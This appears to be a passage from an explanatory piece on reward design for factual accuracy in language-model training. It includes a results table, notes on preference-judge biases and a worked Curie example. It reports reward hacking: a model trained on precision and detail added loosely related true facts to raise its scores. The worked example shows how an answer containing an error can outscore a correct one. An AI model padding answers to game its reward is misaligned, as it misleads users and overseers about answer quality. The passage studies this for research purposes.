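| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
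| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision and more supported claims than rewarding precision alone, but these answers had the lowest win rate with the judge. The researchers found that the model had added general facts that had little to do with the question. Someone who looked only at the claim counts would have chosen this version. Adding the preference term lowered precision by less than two points compared with rewarding precision alone, and raised the win rate by about 11 points.

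*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats overall quality, including coherence and readability, as a separate goal alongside precision and recall. Wang, Yang and colleagues tell their preference judge not to focus on factuality, leaving factuality to the claim checks. This division makes sense because judges that rate whole answers have their own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time, and that they often disagreed with people about vague answers and jargon.

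The weight on the holistic rating, μ, therefore matters. With μ = 0.1 and no reward for detail, the Curie answer with the wrong year gets 0.80 for precision, plus 0.10 if the judge prefers it to the original model's answer. Without its last sentence, the answer gets 0.89 for precision. If the judge then prefers the original model's answer because the shorter one doesn't say when Curie died, the version with the wrong year scores higher, 0.90 to 0.89. A lower weight would prevent this, but it would make it easier for the model to raise its score by adding true statements that nobody asked for.
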